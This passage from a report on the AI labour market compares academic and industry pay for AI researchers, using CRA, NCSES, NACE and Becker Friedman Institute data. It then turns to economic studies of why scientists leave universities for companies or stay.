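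Other people start a PhD and leave early. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, describes a star student with no work experience who left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Hoffmann saw no reason to make students stay once they could get the job they wanted. How often this happens is unknown. Education statistics count these people as holders of bachelor's or master's degrees, even though a university research group trained them, so counts of PhDs understate how many workers academia supplies.

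Retraining produces many AI engineers but apparently few researchers. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo et al., 2026) estimates that about 1,100 of the 3.27 million employees at 403 consulting firms, or one in 3,000, are capable of machine-learning research, with an 80% interval from about 250 to 3,200. The team scored LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models. The same method found only nine researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which is far too low, because the team had no full profiles there and relied on keywords. It also relied on keywords for some of the biggest consultancies, so the real number of capable consultants could be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny share of the firms' employees.

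### Which jobs depend on academia

Academia is very likely the main source of research scientists at AI labs. No lab publishes the share of its research scientists who have PhDs. But if about half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, and PhDs are more common among researchers than engineers, then more than half of its researchers must have one. The advertisements and the leaked Meta list also support this conclusion.

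Academia is a large source of AI engineers at the labs, but probably not the main one. The figure of one half for Anthropic is an average across researchers and engineers, so the share for engineers alone should be lower. The two roles overlap at Anthropic in particular, since the company says its engineers do a lot of research and are often first authors on its papers.

Academic research is a minor source of data scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff at the other companies that employ them. These companies employ most of the 519,000 AI developers, and even if they hired every new computing PhD, they would still have to fill well over 90% of their vacancies some other way.

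### If AI does more of the engineering

Some people expect the PhD to become less important even for research. Machine learning PhD students spend much of their time building experiments, fixing code and waiting for results, and AI agents can now do a good deal of this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI's researchers were recently doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If an agent can turn an idea into a working experiment in an afternoon, a bright graduate without a PhD can test ideas that once took years of technical training to test.

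Employers seem to be relaxing their requirements slightly. In *Degree Requirements are Dropping*, Hatton and Milde found that a smaller share of advertisements for AI engineers required a degree than in 2019, with a clear decline since 2024. But they measured demand for four-year degrees, so their result shows only that some employers have stopped requiring a bachelor's, which is weak evidence about PhDs.

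The usual reply is that choosing the right experiments matters more when they become easier to run. A researcher still has to decide which question is worth the computing power and notice when an impressive result comes from a mistake. Schons and colleagues saw some of this when they gave eight firms a three-day research task. Three firms scored above 90%, yet even highly competent consultancies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior researcher, to set the direction.

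The same trial is less useful as evidence about AI. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the task eight times each and scored between 30% and 40%, but both models date from the summer of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Future models may also get better at choosing research questions, in which case judgement would protect researchers only temporarily.

Judgement matters, as the reply says, but that doesn't mean people need a PhD to acquire it. A doctorate gives students years of practice at choosing problems, with a supervisor to explain their mistakes. Someone who spends the same years in an AI lab, with more computing power and experienced colleagues, might learn as much. For its safety fellowship, OpenAI puts "research ability, technical judgment, and execution" ahead of specific credentials, which suggests it thinks people can develop judgement in more than one way.

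The share of lab staff with PhDs could rise even if the degree became less valuable. If a lab has 100 technical staff, 50 of them with PhDs, and coding agents let it manage without 20 engineers who don't have PhDs, the share rises from 50% to 62.5% without the lab hiring any more researchers. A better test of the degree's value is whether labs give more research scientist jobs to people without doctorates. Google's advertisement for work on agent post-training shows that it is at least willing to consider them.

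## How large is the pay gap at each stage of a career?

In the United States, a new computing PhD typically earns about $180,000 a year in industry. A new assistant professor earns about $128,000 for nine months' work, and a postdoc about $70,000 for the year. The gap is modest for people who go straight into a professorship but large for those who take a postdoc first. It is far larger among the highest earners, since by 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.9 million, about five times the cutoff for the top 1% in universities.

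### University salaries

CRA's *Faculty Salaries* has the most detailed figures on academic pay in computing, covering 134 departments in 2025. The median was $66,504 for postdocs, $131,032 for assistant professors, $149,014 for associate professors and $203,943 for full professors. CRA worked from department averages, so the figures don't show some of the differences between colleagues. For example, a department's top machine-learning researcher could earn far more than its average.

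American universities usually pay professors for a nine-month academic year. Professors can add up to three months of summer pay, mostly from research grants, at one ninth of their salary per month. The National Science Foundation normally covers no more than two of those months. With two months of summer pay, the median assistant professor would earn:

$$\$131{,}032 \times \frac{11}{9} \approx \$160{,}150$$

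A third month of summer pay would bring the total to about $174,700. Professors without grants may get none, so comparisons with industry should use a range.

CRA labels its postdoc salaries as nine-month figures too, but postdocs normally work all year. The survey of new PhDs discussed below found a very similar annual salary, so $66,504 is probably close to a postdoc's full-year salary. CRA doesn't report stipends for PhD students. As a rough guide, the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship has recently paid $37,000 a year, and some wealthy universities pay more.

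Professors get their large raises through promotion. The median for newly hired assistant professors was $128,000, only about $3,000 below the median for all assistant professors. Associate professors with at least eight years in that rank earned less than those with fewer years ($146,050 against $151,794). Private computer science departments paid assistant professors $147,000 and full professors $230,000, compared with $129,000 and $201,000 at public ones.

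American tenure-track pay was 11.7% lower in 2025–26 than in 2019–20 after adjusting for inflation, according to CUPA-HR, an association for university human resources staff. Annual raises had not exceeded inflation in ten years. These figures cover all subjects, and computing professors may have done better than professors in fields such as history.

The Becker Friedman Institute study found that average academic pay in AI rose from $73,000 in 2001 to $87,000 in 2021, which is a fall of 22% after inflation. Real pay for academic scientists in all subjects fell by only 0.8% over the same period. But the AI average includes PhD students and part-time teachers, whose numbers grew quickly along with the field. The economists think this explains much of the fall, so the 22% figure is a poor guide to how a typical AI professor's pay changed.

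Second jobs in industry brought in 7.6% of academic AI researchers' earnings in 2017–2021, up from 6.3% in 2001–2016, not counting most consulting fees.

### A starting salary based on three employers

One widely quoted figure for starting pay in industry comes from the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), which asks its members what they expect to pay new graduates. NACE's *Winter 2026 Salary Survey* (2026) put the average for computer science PhDs at $121,667, down 4.2% from a year earlier. The previous survey had shown a 9.2% fall.

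If companies pay new PhDs less than universities pay new assistant professors, and the amount is falling, it is hard to see where the reports of enormous AI salaries come from.

The small sample explains most of the puzzle, as NACE's full tables show that the average comes from three employers. The mean is $121,667, the median $115,000 and the upper quartile $135,000, so two employers must have answered $115,000 and the third $135,000. Without the third employer's answer, the average would have fallen by 9.5% instead of 4.2%. NACE advises caution with its doctoral figures. They cover only base salary, and the 101 organisations that agreed to be named include Hormel Foods, Kohl's and Phillips 66, but no AI lab and none of the largest technology companies.

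NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector* is a much better source because it draws on hundreds of new computing PhDs. Among those who finished in 2024 and had a definite job in the United States, the median expected salary was $180,000 in industry, $100,000 in academic jobs other than postdocs, and $70,000 in postdocs. Computing had the highest industry median of any field, above mathematics ($150,000) and engineering ($125,000). The $180,000 figure may understate what companies pay, since NCSES counts government and non-profit employers as industry.

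The $100,000 is lower than CRA's $128,000 for new assistant professors, probably because many of these graduates took other academic jobs. In CRA's data, median pay was $103,375 for newly hired teaching professors and $82,612 for new staff researchers.

With two months of summer pay, a new assistant professor would earn about $156,000, or 13% less than the median graduate in industry. A postdoc earns 61% less than that graduate. The ordinary starting salary in industry is therefore fairly close to an assistant professor's, though higher. But that salary excludes other compensation, mostly shares, which make up much of the pay at large technology companies.

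### How shares and options count

Total compensation is salary, bonus and the value of shares or options. Suppose a company grants a new employee shares worth $400,000, delivered in four equal yearly instalments. Recruiters would count this as $100,000 a year. If the share price halves before the first instalment, the employee gets shares worth $50,000 that year.

Options are riskier, because they only give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An employee with options on 10,000 shares at $20 each would gain $300,000 if the price rose to $50, and nothing if it fell to $15. Startup employees may also have nobody to sell their shares to. According to *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, employees gain only if the company does well, the terms are favourable and they can sell the shares.

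InterviewPal's *Meta Research Scientist Salaries* shows that shares quickly become the largest part of pay as researchers move up. At E3 and E4, the two lowest levels listed, average pay was $275,000 and $280,000, of which $100,000 was shares. At E5 the total was $500,000. At E6 it was $1.27 million, including $930,000 in shares and $285,000 in base salary. People reported these figures themselves, and the sample must be small at the higher levels, because the average at E7 ($944,000) was lower than at E6. It is still believable that base salary rises by about 70% between E3 and E7 and that most of the increase in total pay comes from shares.

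The top AI labs and trading firms pay more from the start. *월가·실리콘밸리 '수학천재' 영입전…신입 연봉 100만달러 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says new recruits at both usually get packages of $350,000 to $500,000. *硅谷与华尔街争抢20多岁数学天才* (红星新闻, 2026) gives the same range for trading firms alone, so it may fit AI labs less well. One headhunter told 红星新闻 of a $1.5 million entry-level offer. Davies's *Morning Coffee*, citing Bloomberg, says trading firms may pay as much as $800,000 to first-year recruits with PhDs in fields like machine learning. These packages go to a small number of people whom several rich employers want at once, and some of them don't have PhDs.

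Visa records give firmer but incomplete evidence. American companies must state a salary when they apply to hire a foreign worker on an H-1B visa, and McMurray's *The highest paying AI jobs* covers applications since the start of 2025. Anthropic's salaries averaged about $264,000, with five above $1 million in 2026. OpenAI's highest was $685,000. Machine-learning and AI staff at the bank JPMorgan averaged $175,000, close to the NCSES median for new PhDs.

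These records exclude shares and may also exclude bonuses. In 2025, the 110 employees in OpenAI's London office received an average of more than $1 million in wages and more than $2 million in shares. Across OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, share awards averaged $1.5 million that year, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. That average covers staff in every kind of job, and a few very large awards could raise it well above what a typical employee received. It also depends on how investors value the company.

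The most famous figure, a $100 million signing bonus at Meta, comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman was describing a rival's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff, so the figure is best treated as a claim about a few offers at most. Fortune estimates that fewer than 1,000 research scientists are at the centre of this competition.

| Career stage | University | Industry |
|---|---|---|
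| PhD student | About $37,000 on a national fellowship | – |
| First job after the PhD | Postdoc: $66,504 | Median salary: $180,000 |
| | New assistant professor: $128,000 ($156,000 with summer pay) | Top AI labs and trading firms, total: often $350,000 to $500,000; up to $800,000 at trading firms |
| Before tenure | Assistant professor: $131,032 ($160,000) | Meta E4, total: $280,000 |
| After tenure | Associate professor: $149,014 ($182,000) | Meta E5, total: $500,000 |
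| Senior | Full professor: $203,943 ($249,000) | Meta E6 and E7, total: $0.9 million to $1.3 million |
| Threshold for the top 1% of AI researchers, 2021 | $392,000 | $1.94 million |

The amounts in brackets assume two months of summer pay. The match between professors and Meta's levels is rough, because companies promote people at very different speeds and many researchers never reach E6. The last row is in 2015 dollars.

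### The average and the top since 2001

The Becker Friedman Institute study has the best evidence on how the gap has grown. In 2001, the pay threshold for the top 1% was $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia. By 2021, it was $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia. The gap grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by 75%.

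Over twenty years, the pay threshold for the top 10% rose from $236,300 to $517,300 in industry, but only from $183,500 to $185,700 in academia, an increase of 1%.

Average pay also diverged, but much less. In 2001–2010, male AI researchers in industry earned 21% more than those in academia ($120,000 against $99,000), and the gap for women was 11%. In 2011–2021, the gap was 70% for men ($158,000 against $93,000) and 47% for women ($113,000 against $77,000). These figures overstate the increase for people with finished PhDs because the academic group included a growing number of students.

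The economists average the logarithms of people's pay and then convert back, which gives a lower figure than an ordinary average. For two people earning $50,000 and $200,000, the ordinary average is $125,000, but this method gives $100,000. This sensibly limits the influence of a few huge salaries, but it also makes the averages a poor guide to pay at the top.

All these amounts are in 2015 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 35% over the following decade, so $1.94 million would be about $2.6 million in 2025 dollars. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release and the bidding of 2025 and 2026.

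Stock options complicate the comparison further because the payroll data include them only once employees use them. The data include shares when employees receive them, but not later gains on those shares. Someone who builds up options for five years and uses them all in 2021 appears to earn far more that year than in the years before. A researcher with $3 million in unused options may appear to have ordinary pay. The economists think that, on balance, the data somewhat understate top pay in industry.

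The $1.5 million gap compares the top earners in industry with the top earners in universities. These are different people, and some of those in industry may have run large teams at Google for years, so the gap isn't what a leading professor would gain by leaving. It also describes a very small part of the market, since about 225 of the roughly 22,500 AI researchers in industry would be above the threshold.

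Companies may be willing to pay so much partly because experiments have become expensive. In Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*, Yang Ling, an assistant professor at Peking University, says that one experiment can cost millions or tens of millions of yuan, and that a top researcher can spare a company many useless ones. If an AI lab spends $500 million a year on experiments and one researcher's judgement saves 1% of that, the lab saves $5 million a year, enough to justify a salary that would make no sense at a company spending $1 million on computing. Such savings give employers little reason to raise pay for an average engineer, whose work doesn't change which experiments the lab runs.

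### What academics gained by moving

Another part of the Becker Friedman Institute study gives a better measure of what an academic gains by leaving. The economists followed academics who changed jobs and compared those who joined companies with those who moved to another university, matching them by age, field and year. Because people who change jobs often get a raise, this is a fairer comparison than one with academics who stayed where they were.

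Three years after the move, those who had joined companies were earning 63% more relative to the comparison group. In logarithms, the difference between the two groups' pay growth was 0.49:

$$e^{0.49} - 1 \approx 0.63$$

Suppose two researchers each earn $60,000, and one moves to another university while the other joins a company. If the first is earning $75,000 three years later, the second would be earning about $122,000, or 63% more. Allowing for the margin of error, the premium is between about 54% and 73%. It was 34% in the year of the move and grew after that. For scientists in all fields, the premium after three years was 23%.

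The 63% premium mostly reflects people early in their careers. Two years before moving, the researchers who went to industry earned about $57,000 a year, while those who stayed in universities earned about $90,000. (The economists report the logarithm of quarterly pay, converted here to yearly dollars.) Many of those who left were probably PhD students or postdocs, and matching by age doesn't separate a 33-year-old postdoc from a 33-year-old assistant professor. Part of the premium may therefore be the raise people get when they finish training.

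A 63% raise on $57,000 is only about $36,000 a year, far less than the $1.5 million gap between the top earners. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, and everyone in the company group had spent at least four years in academia and then at least four in industry. A similar study of moves in 2025 or 2026 would quite likely find a larger premium. The size of the premium doesn't show whether people left because of the money.

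### Ten years after the PhD

A simple example shows how these differences add up. Consider someone who finishes a PhD, spends two years as a postdoc, works for six years as an assistant professor and then gets tenure. Using CRA's medians, with two months of summer pay for the eight years as a professor, the ten-year total would be:

$$2 \times \$66{,}504 + 6 \times \$160{,}150 + 2 \times \$182{,}128 \approx \$1.46 \text{ million}$$

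The other paths in the table are company jobs with the same pay every year. None of the totals are adjusted for tax, inflation or raises within a job.

| Path | Pay per year | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Two years as a postdoc, then a professorship | $66,504 to $182,128 | $1.46 million |
| Industry job at NACE's average | $121,667 | $1.22 million |
| Industry job at NCSES's median | $180,000 | $1.80 million |
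| Meta's E4 average, including shares | $280,000 | $2.80 million |
| Top AI lab, middle of the reported range | $425,000 | $4.25 million |

An ordinary industry job, taken here as the NCSES median, pays about $340,000 more over the ten years than the academic path. Two thirds of that difference ($227,000) comes from the two postdoc years. Someone who skipped the postdoc and became an assistant professor would earn $1.69 million, only $110,000 less than in industry. For computer scientists who can do this, pay is a much weaker reason to avoid academia than headlines imply, at least when the alternative is an ordinary industry job.

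When the alternative is a top AI lab, the difference is almost $2.8 million, and the postdoc hardly changes it. Anyone whose yearly stock grant matched OpenAI's 2025 average would earn far more, though it would be unwise to plan on that. Few people could count on keeping a job at a top lab for ten years either, while a tenured professor's job is among the most secure.

With NACE's figure, the industry path pays less than the academic one and almost exactly the same as the academic path without summer pay. The result reverses depending on which of two published "average starting salaries" is used.

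Assuming flat salaries probably favours academia, because the professor still gets two promotions while the person in industry never gets a raise. If industry pay grew by 3% a year after inflation, the ordinary industry job would bring in about $2.06 million, and the difference would be about $600,000.

The example also assumes that the postdoc gets a professorship, which many don't. A postdoc who left after two years for an industry job at $180,000 would earn $1.57 million over the ten years, more than one who became a professor. But this assumes that companies would pay a former postdoc as much as someone who had joined them two years earlier.

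### The lasting cost of a postdoc

Research on biomedical scientists suggests that employers often pay former postdocs less. *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (Kahn and Ginther, 2017) compared people with American biomedical PhDs who started in a postdoc with those who went straight into other jobs. Former postdocs gave up roughly a fifth of their potential earnings over the first 15 years of their careers. They earned less while they were postdocs, and those who later worked outside academia didn't catch up.

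Kahn and Ginther conclude that a postdoc is necessary for a tenure-track job in this field but doesn't raise salaries elsewhere. In KU News' *Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (2017), Ginther said that most postdocs would be better off taking a job as soon as they finished their PhD.

A postdoc can lower later pay even if companies don't look down on postdocs. If industry pay rises by 3% with each year of experience, and a company gives no credit for a two-year postdoc, the former postdoc will always be two raises, or about 6%, behind someone who went straight into industry. That is on top of the money lost during the postdoc.

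The estimated long-term pay penalty for doing a postdoc depends on how experience is counted. Ten years after the PhD, someone who did a four-year postdoc has six years of industry experience and may earn much less than a colleague with ten, but about the same as a colleague with six. Comparing people with equal industry experience can therefore make the penalty disappear, but it leaves out the four years of industry experience given up for the postdoc. For a graduate deciding whether to take a postdoc, the comparison at ten years after the PhD is the useful one.

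Some of the difference may also reflect who becomes a postdoc. People who care less about money are probably more willing to accept the low salary, and might have chosen lower-paid jobs later anyway. Others may take a postdoc because they have no good offer from a company.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI. Biomedical postdocs often last longer than two years, and most computer scientists can avoid one. Someone who spends two years training language models at a university might learn exactly what an AI lab wants, and the lab could then count that time fully as work experience. But the immediate loss of pay from doing a postdoc is larger in computing. In 2024, a first industry job in computing paid $110,000 a year more than a postdoc, compared with $60,000 more in biology, according to NCSES.

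The academic reward for taking a postdoc is also uncertain. According to *What’s another year*, postdoc experience no longer significantly improves a person's chances of a tenure-track job in science and engineering as a whole. This is compatible with Kahn and Ginther's finding for biomedicine, because universities may hire almost nobody without a postdoc and still turn away most of those who have one.

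### Outside the United States

In Canada, where CRA reports twelve-month salaries, median pay in 2025 was C$141,263 for assistant professors and C$252,500 for full professors. The assistant professor median is only about US$100,000, so a Canadian academic has more to gain by joining an American company than an American academic does. Each median is based on six departments.

The available figures for Europe cover PhD-level jobs in all subjects. Revelio Labs' *Europe’s Bid for PhD Talent Is No Match for US Private Dollars* (2025) found that average pay in European advertisements requiring a PhD rose from $60,000 to $62,500 between January 2024 and September 2025. In the United States it rose from $91,400 to $103,000. The private sector drove the American increase, while academic pay stalled. These averages are of little use for estimating pay at AI labs, and a few employers in Europe, such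 as OpenAI's London office, pay on an American scale.

Companies in Israel were offering sought-after AI researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus options in September 2026, according to industry sources quoted by Globes. At three shekels to the dollar, that is $200,000 to $360,000 a year before options. A recruitment agency put average pay for generative AI developers at about 46,800 shekels a month in the first half of 2025, slightly below the bottom of the range for researchers.

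In China, Yang, the founder of an AI startup, told Yicai Global that PhD graduates from the best laboratories at Peking and Tsinghua universities could get several million yuan a year at large technology firms, including shares and options. Two million yuan is a little under $300,000, so these offers may match those of American labs. Yang expects the shortage of AI talent to ease within five years as universities train more people and companies develop their own, and only the very best researchers to remain critical.

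## How far does pay explain the decision to leave?

Pay matters, probably a great deal to people offered several times their university salary. But the data on AI researchers don't show how many of those who left would have stayed if offered less. The companies that raised pay after 2012 also had far more computing power than universities, so researchers who moved usually got both higher pay and more computing power. Studies of scientists in other fields show that people differ greatly in how much money it takes to get them to move.

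### Pay plus everything else

In the standard economic model, a researcher compares two totals. Each total is the job's pay, *W*, plus *V*, the dollar value the researcher puts on everything else about the job, such as freedom to choose problems, security, colleagues and equipment. The researcher leaves academia (A) for industry (I) when the industry total is higher:

$$W_I + V_I > W_A + V_A \qquad\text{or}\qquad W_I - W_A > V_A - V_I$$

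The right-hand side of the second version is the compensating differential, the extra pay this person demands for giving up the academic job's non-pay features. It is negative for someone who would take a pay cut to get the company job.

Suppose two assistant professors, Maya and Tom, each earn $156,000 a year including summer pay, and a company offers each of them $250,000, which is $94,000 more. Maya's compensating differential, the extra pay she would need to leave, is $60,000, so she takes the offer. Tom cares more about choosing his own research and would need an extra $120,000, so he stays.

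The company could win Tom over by raising its offer to $280,000. It could also keep the salary at $250,000 and promise him computing power that he values at $30,000 a year. His compensating differential would then fall to $90,000, just below the $94,000 in extra pay on offer, and he would leave. Because he would have stayed if either the extra pay or the computing power had been missing, no meaningful percentage of his decision can be assigned to money. There is an answer, however, to how many more people would leave if pay rose by a given amount and nothing else changed.

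How many more researchers leave when industry offers rise depends on how many are already close to leaving. If half of a department would leave for an extra $50,000 and the other half wouldn't leave even for an extra $500,000, raising offers from $94,000 to $124,000 above university pay would persuade no one else to leave.

### The people who leave are different

Comparing the pay of leavers and stayers doesn't show how much money the stayers turned down. Economists explain this with the Roy model, which is based on Andrew Roy's 1951 work on how people choose occupations. Each researcher has two potential incomes, one in academia and one in industry, and we see only the one they chose.

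| Researcher | Would earn at a university | Would earn in industry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | $120,000 | $300,000 | Leaves |
| Omar | $130,000 | $150,000 | Stays |

Lena gained $180,000 a year by leaving, and Omar gives up $20,000 a year by staying in academia, so the average gain from leaving would be $100,000 for the two of them. None of these figures can be found by comparing their actual salaries, which are $300,000 for Lena and $130,000 for Omar. That comparison could lead someone to conclude that Omar loves academia enough to give up $170,000 a year.

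In *Not All That Glitters is Gold*, a draft paper from Harvard Business School, Boudou (2025) estimated what science and engineering PhDs who graduated in the United States between 1970 and 2013 would have earned in the sector they didn't choose. The method uses the year of graduation, because a chemist who finishes when companies are hiring heavily is more likely to join one than an equally good chemist who finishes in a bad year. If the quality of graduates doesn't vary with company hiring, comparing graduates from good and bad hiring years helps to show what the same kind of person would earn in each sector.

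In the raw data, people who started in industry earned $67,000 a year more over their careers than people who started in academia. Boudou estimated that the average PhD would earn $118,000 in industry and $88,000 in academia, a gap of $30,000. Some of the difference between the two gaps may come from Boudou's use of logarithms, which limit the influence of very high salaries, but much of it is probably due to selection. Earning potential in one sector was also a poor guide to potential in the other, since someone above the median in academia had a 62% chance of being above it in industry.

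The same caution applies to the 63% pay premium that the Becker Friedman Institute economists found for AI researchers who moved to companies, because it describes only people who chose to move. Those who stayed may have had less to gain, or may have cared less about the extra pay.

### What scientists pay to publish

Freedom to publish is the academic privilege that economists have studied most closely. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999; published as a journal article in 2004) uses the fact that biologists finishing a postdoc often receive several job offers before they accept one. It compares the offers made to each person, which avoids the selection problem by removing differences in ability.

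Stern surveyed 107 biologists in 1998 and 1999 and kept the 66 who had at least two research job offers. They had 166 offers between them, with usable salary data for 123. Across all the offers, firms that allowed publishing paid about the same as firms that didn't. Among offers to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 24% less (a log coefficient of –0.27).

An invented example shows how both results can be true. A strong biologist gets three offers of $75,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $100,000 from a firm that forbids it. A weaker biologist gets one offer of $45,000 with publishing and three of $60,000 without. For each biologist, the offers that allow publishing pay 25% less. But if we pool the offers, the averages are $67,500 with publishing and $70,000 without, a difference of less than 4%. The gap shrinks because the stronger biologist gets most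 of the offers that allow publishing.

More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the finding depends on at most about a dozen that did not. When Stern left out academic employers, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. A related result was more robust. Even among non-academic employers, those offering the strongest incentives to publish paid about 20% less than those offering the weakest. Stern also warned that biologists with PhDs might be unusually attached to science.

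If we apply the 24% to computing anyway, a $180,000 job that forbids publishing would be worth about $137,000 to a scientist with these tastes. That is less than the $156,000 a new assistant professor can earn, so a publishing ban could be enough to keep this person at a university. A $425,000 offer from a top AI lab with the same ban would be worth $323,000, still about twice the professor's pay, so the ban would rarely be enough to make someone turn it down.

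Scientists also vary more than averages like Stern's show. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

*The Price of Silence*, an earlier paper by Sauermann and Roach, estimates how much pay 1,400 life scientists would give up to be able to publish. Sauermann and Roach asked each scientist for the lowest salary they would accept in several imaginary company jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. The difference between a scientist's answers is the price they put on publishing. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Because the jobs were imaginary, people may have exaggerated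 how much they cared about publishing, though it is less obvious why anyone would exaggerate their indifference.

Because scientists vary so much in how they value publishing, a company that keeps its research secret may not have to pay extra for it. Suppose it needs 10 researchers and 30 qualified people don't care about publishing. It can hire all 10 at the normal salary, even if the average scientist would demand an extra $50,000. This works less well for a lab that wants the best people. In the 2014 study, candidates who rated their own ability highly or trained at top institutions placed a higher monetary value on publishing, and they also expected higher pay from jobs that allowed it.

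Three years after moving, AI researchers who joined companies wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than those who moved between universities, according to the Becker Friedman Institute study. Many of them may have been willing to stop publishing without extra pay, so the 63% pay premium is not necessarily compensation for publishing less.

### How much extra pay people need

Researchers in universities and companies have different priorities, though the differences are smaller than the stereotypes suggest. *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) uses 33,776 survey responses collected between 1995 and 2006 from people with American doctorates. Respondents rated how important various features of a job were to them, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very).

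| | Academia, basic research | Academia, applied | Industry, basic research | Industry, applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average salary (1995 dollars) | $55,285 | $59,236 | $74,365 | $78,632 |
| Importance of salary | 3.39 | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| Importance of independence | 3.76 | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| Importance of contributing to society | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.32 |

Academics rated the importance of salary only about a tenth of a point lower than people in industry did. Still, someone who rated it a full point higher was 12 percentage points less likely to work in academia, or 9 percentage points after adjusting for earnings. People who gave higher ratings to independence or contributing to society were more likely to work in academia, by similar amounts. But people answered these questions after they had chosen a sector, and may have learned to value what their job gave them.

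Agarwal and Ohyama conclude that scientists choose between academia and industry according to their tastes, while ability matters more within academia. University scientists who had won grants during their PhD or came from highly ranked programmes were more likely to do basic research, but industry scientists with the same backgrounds were not.

Agarwal and Ohyama also dispute part of Stern's interpretation. Scientists doing basic research in companies earned less than their applied colleagues only in the first few years, and about the same for most of their careers. Agarwal and Ohyama think this is because companies give them equipment and skilled colleagues that make them more productive. Pay differences between jobs would then partly reflect the resources each job provides, as well as researchers' preferences.

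Boudou put a figure on the whole bundle of academic attractions, using a version of the model in which pay enters as a logarithm. In that version, α is how much a person prefers industry for reasons other than pay, β is how strongly the person responds to pay, and the extra pay needed, as a multiple of the academic salary, is:

$$\frac{P}{W_A} = e^{-\alpha/\beta} - 1$$

The estimate of –α/β was 0.9, which gives a premium of about 1.5 times the academic salary. A company would therefore have to pay the average scientist about 2.5 times their academic salary to make them indifferent between academia and industry. The 40% of scientists least likely to enter industry would need a premium of 3.8 times their academic salary, so a professor in that group earning $156,000 would need almost $750,000 in total. About 8% of scientists needed no premium.

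These premiums seem to overstate how much researchers prefer universities. Boudou assumes that everyone could have had a job in either sector, so a biologist who stayed at a university because no company was hiring counts as someone who prefers universities. The data also end in 2013 and cover all of science. In computing, the median industry salary for new PhDs is $180,000, which is 1.4 times a new assistant professor's nine-month salary, yet most graduates with a known job choose industry. That salary is 2.6 times a postdoc's $70,000, though, so the money it takes to attract a graduate depends heavily on which academic job the graduate could get.

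The variation between people is more believable than the average. Scientists with the highest earning potential in industry needed a premium of about 0.2 times their academic salary, compared with 1.5 times for those with low potential. If the same is true in AI, companies can hire the academics best suited to industry for a fairly small premium, but must offer a larger one for each additional hire.

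Universities can sometimes keep good people while the pay gap grows. Hiraiwa, Braguinsky and Agarwal (2026), in *If We Build It, We Will Come*, studied engineers who graduated from Tokyo Imperial University between 1879 and 1918. Academic pay was close to industry pay at first and fell well behind as Japan industrialised, yet a disproportionate and rising share of the top-ranked graduates became professors. The professors had won more control over their universities, made research central to the job and founded research institutes. Using a model fitted to the careers of 258 top graduates, the economists estimate that without these changes the universities would have lost more than 40% of their best faculty by the 1930s. AI researchers are harder to keep, because computing power is one of the things they most want besides pay, and companies have more of it.

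### What AI researchers say about leaving and staying

CSET surveyed 254 people with AI PhDs from leading American universities. Between 64% and 70% rated each of the following as extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research. International graduates were concerned about salary more often than US citizens were. Some 80% had planned on an academic career in the United States and 60% on the American private sector, so at least 40% had been considering both. A pay rise is most likely to sway people who are torn between two careers.

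Calling something "extremely important" doesn't show how much money a person would give up for it, and "growth" could include growth in pay. CSET also ran the survey before ChatGPT was released. The best-paid jobs have since become much more lucrative and may have become harder to combine with a university post. Anasse Bari, a computer science professor at New York University, told Sternlicht that part-time arrangements had declined because companies now offer millions for a full-time commitment, though other professors saw no change. A graduate who told CSET that both research ownership and salary mattered might find it harder to get both today.

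Academics who watch others leave disagree about the main reason. Hoffmann, the Chicago department chair, told Sternlicht that "the biggest thing to me is the salaries". According to 张, Joey Gonzalez at Berkeley stressed equipment, saying that anyone with access to industry's research resources would find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have very little equipment. Both could be right, since Hoffmann was talking about PhD students, who gain a lot from any industry salary because they live on stipends. Gonzalez was talking about professors on leave, who are already comfortable if they have tenure.

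Companies also offer recruits attention from their leaders. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern University was trying to recruit a promising PhD when Google invited the same person to meet co-founder Sergey Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai at its headquarters. Birnbaum asked how he and his colleagues could compete with that.

Some researchers have reasons for staying in academia that would be hard to offset with a slightly higher salary. Bari has turned down many job offers, puts the university first, and argues that academic labs are among the few places still exploring alternatives to today's dominant kind of AI model. Luís Amaral, also at Northwestern, worries that AI companies exaggerate what their models can do and will cause serious harm to society and the environment. Chandar and Frazier, who decided against joining AI companies, fear that society will lose the expertise it needs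 to govern what those companies build.

Personal accounts like these help identify which motives exist, but they are poor evidence of how common each one is. All of these come from people who stayed in academia. People who leave also have a reason to cite computing power rather than money, because it sounds better.

*Matching or Clashing* (Dreier, Goethner and Lawson, 2025) avoids some of these problems by checking what people did later. It surveyed 469 scientists in the German state of Thuringia around the start of 2020 and looked up their jobs in June 2023. By then, 54 (11.5%) worked in the private sector. The best predictor of a move was whether they had intended to leave. An offer from industry made departure more likely for those who wanted to go, but those who had received an offer and didn't want to leave were the least likely of all to move.

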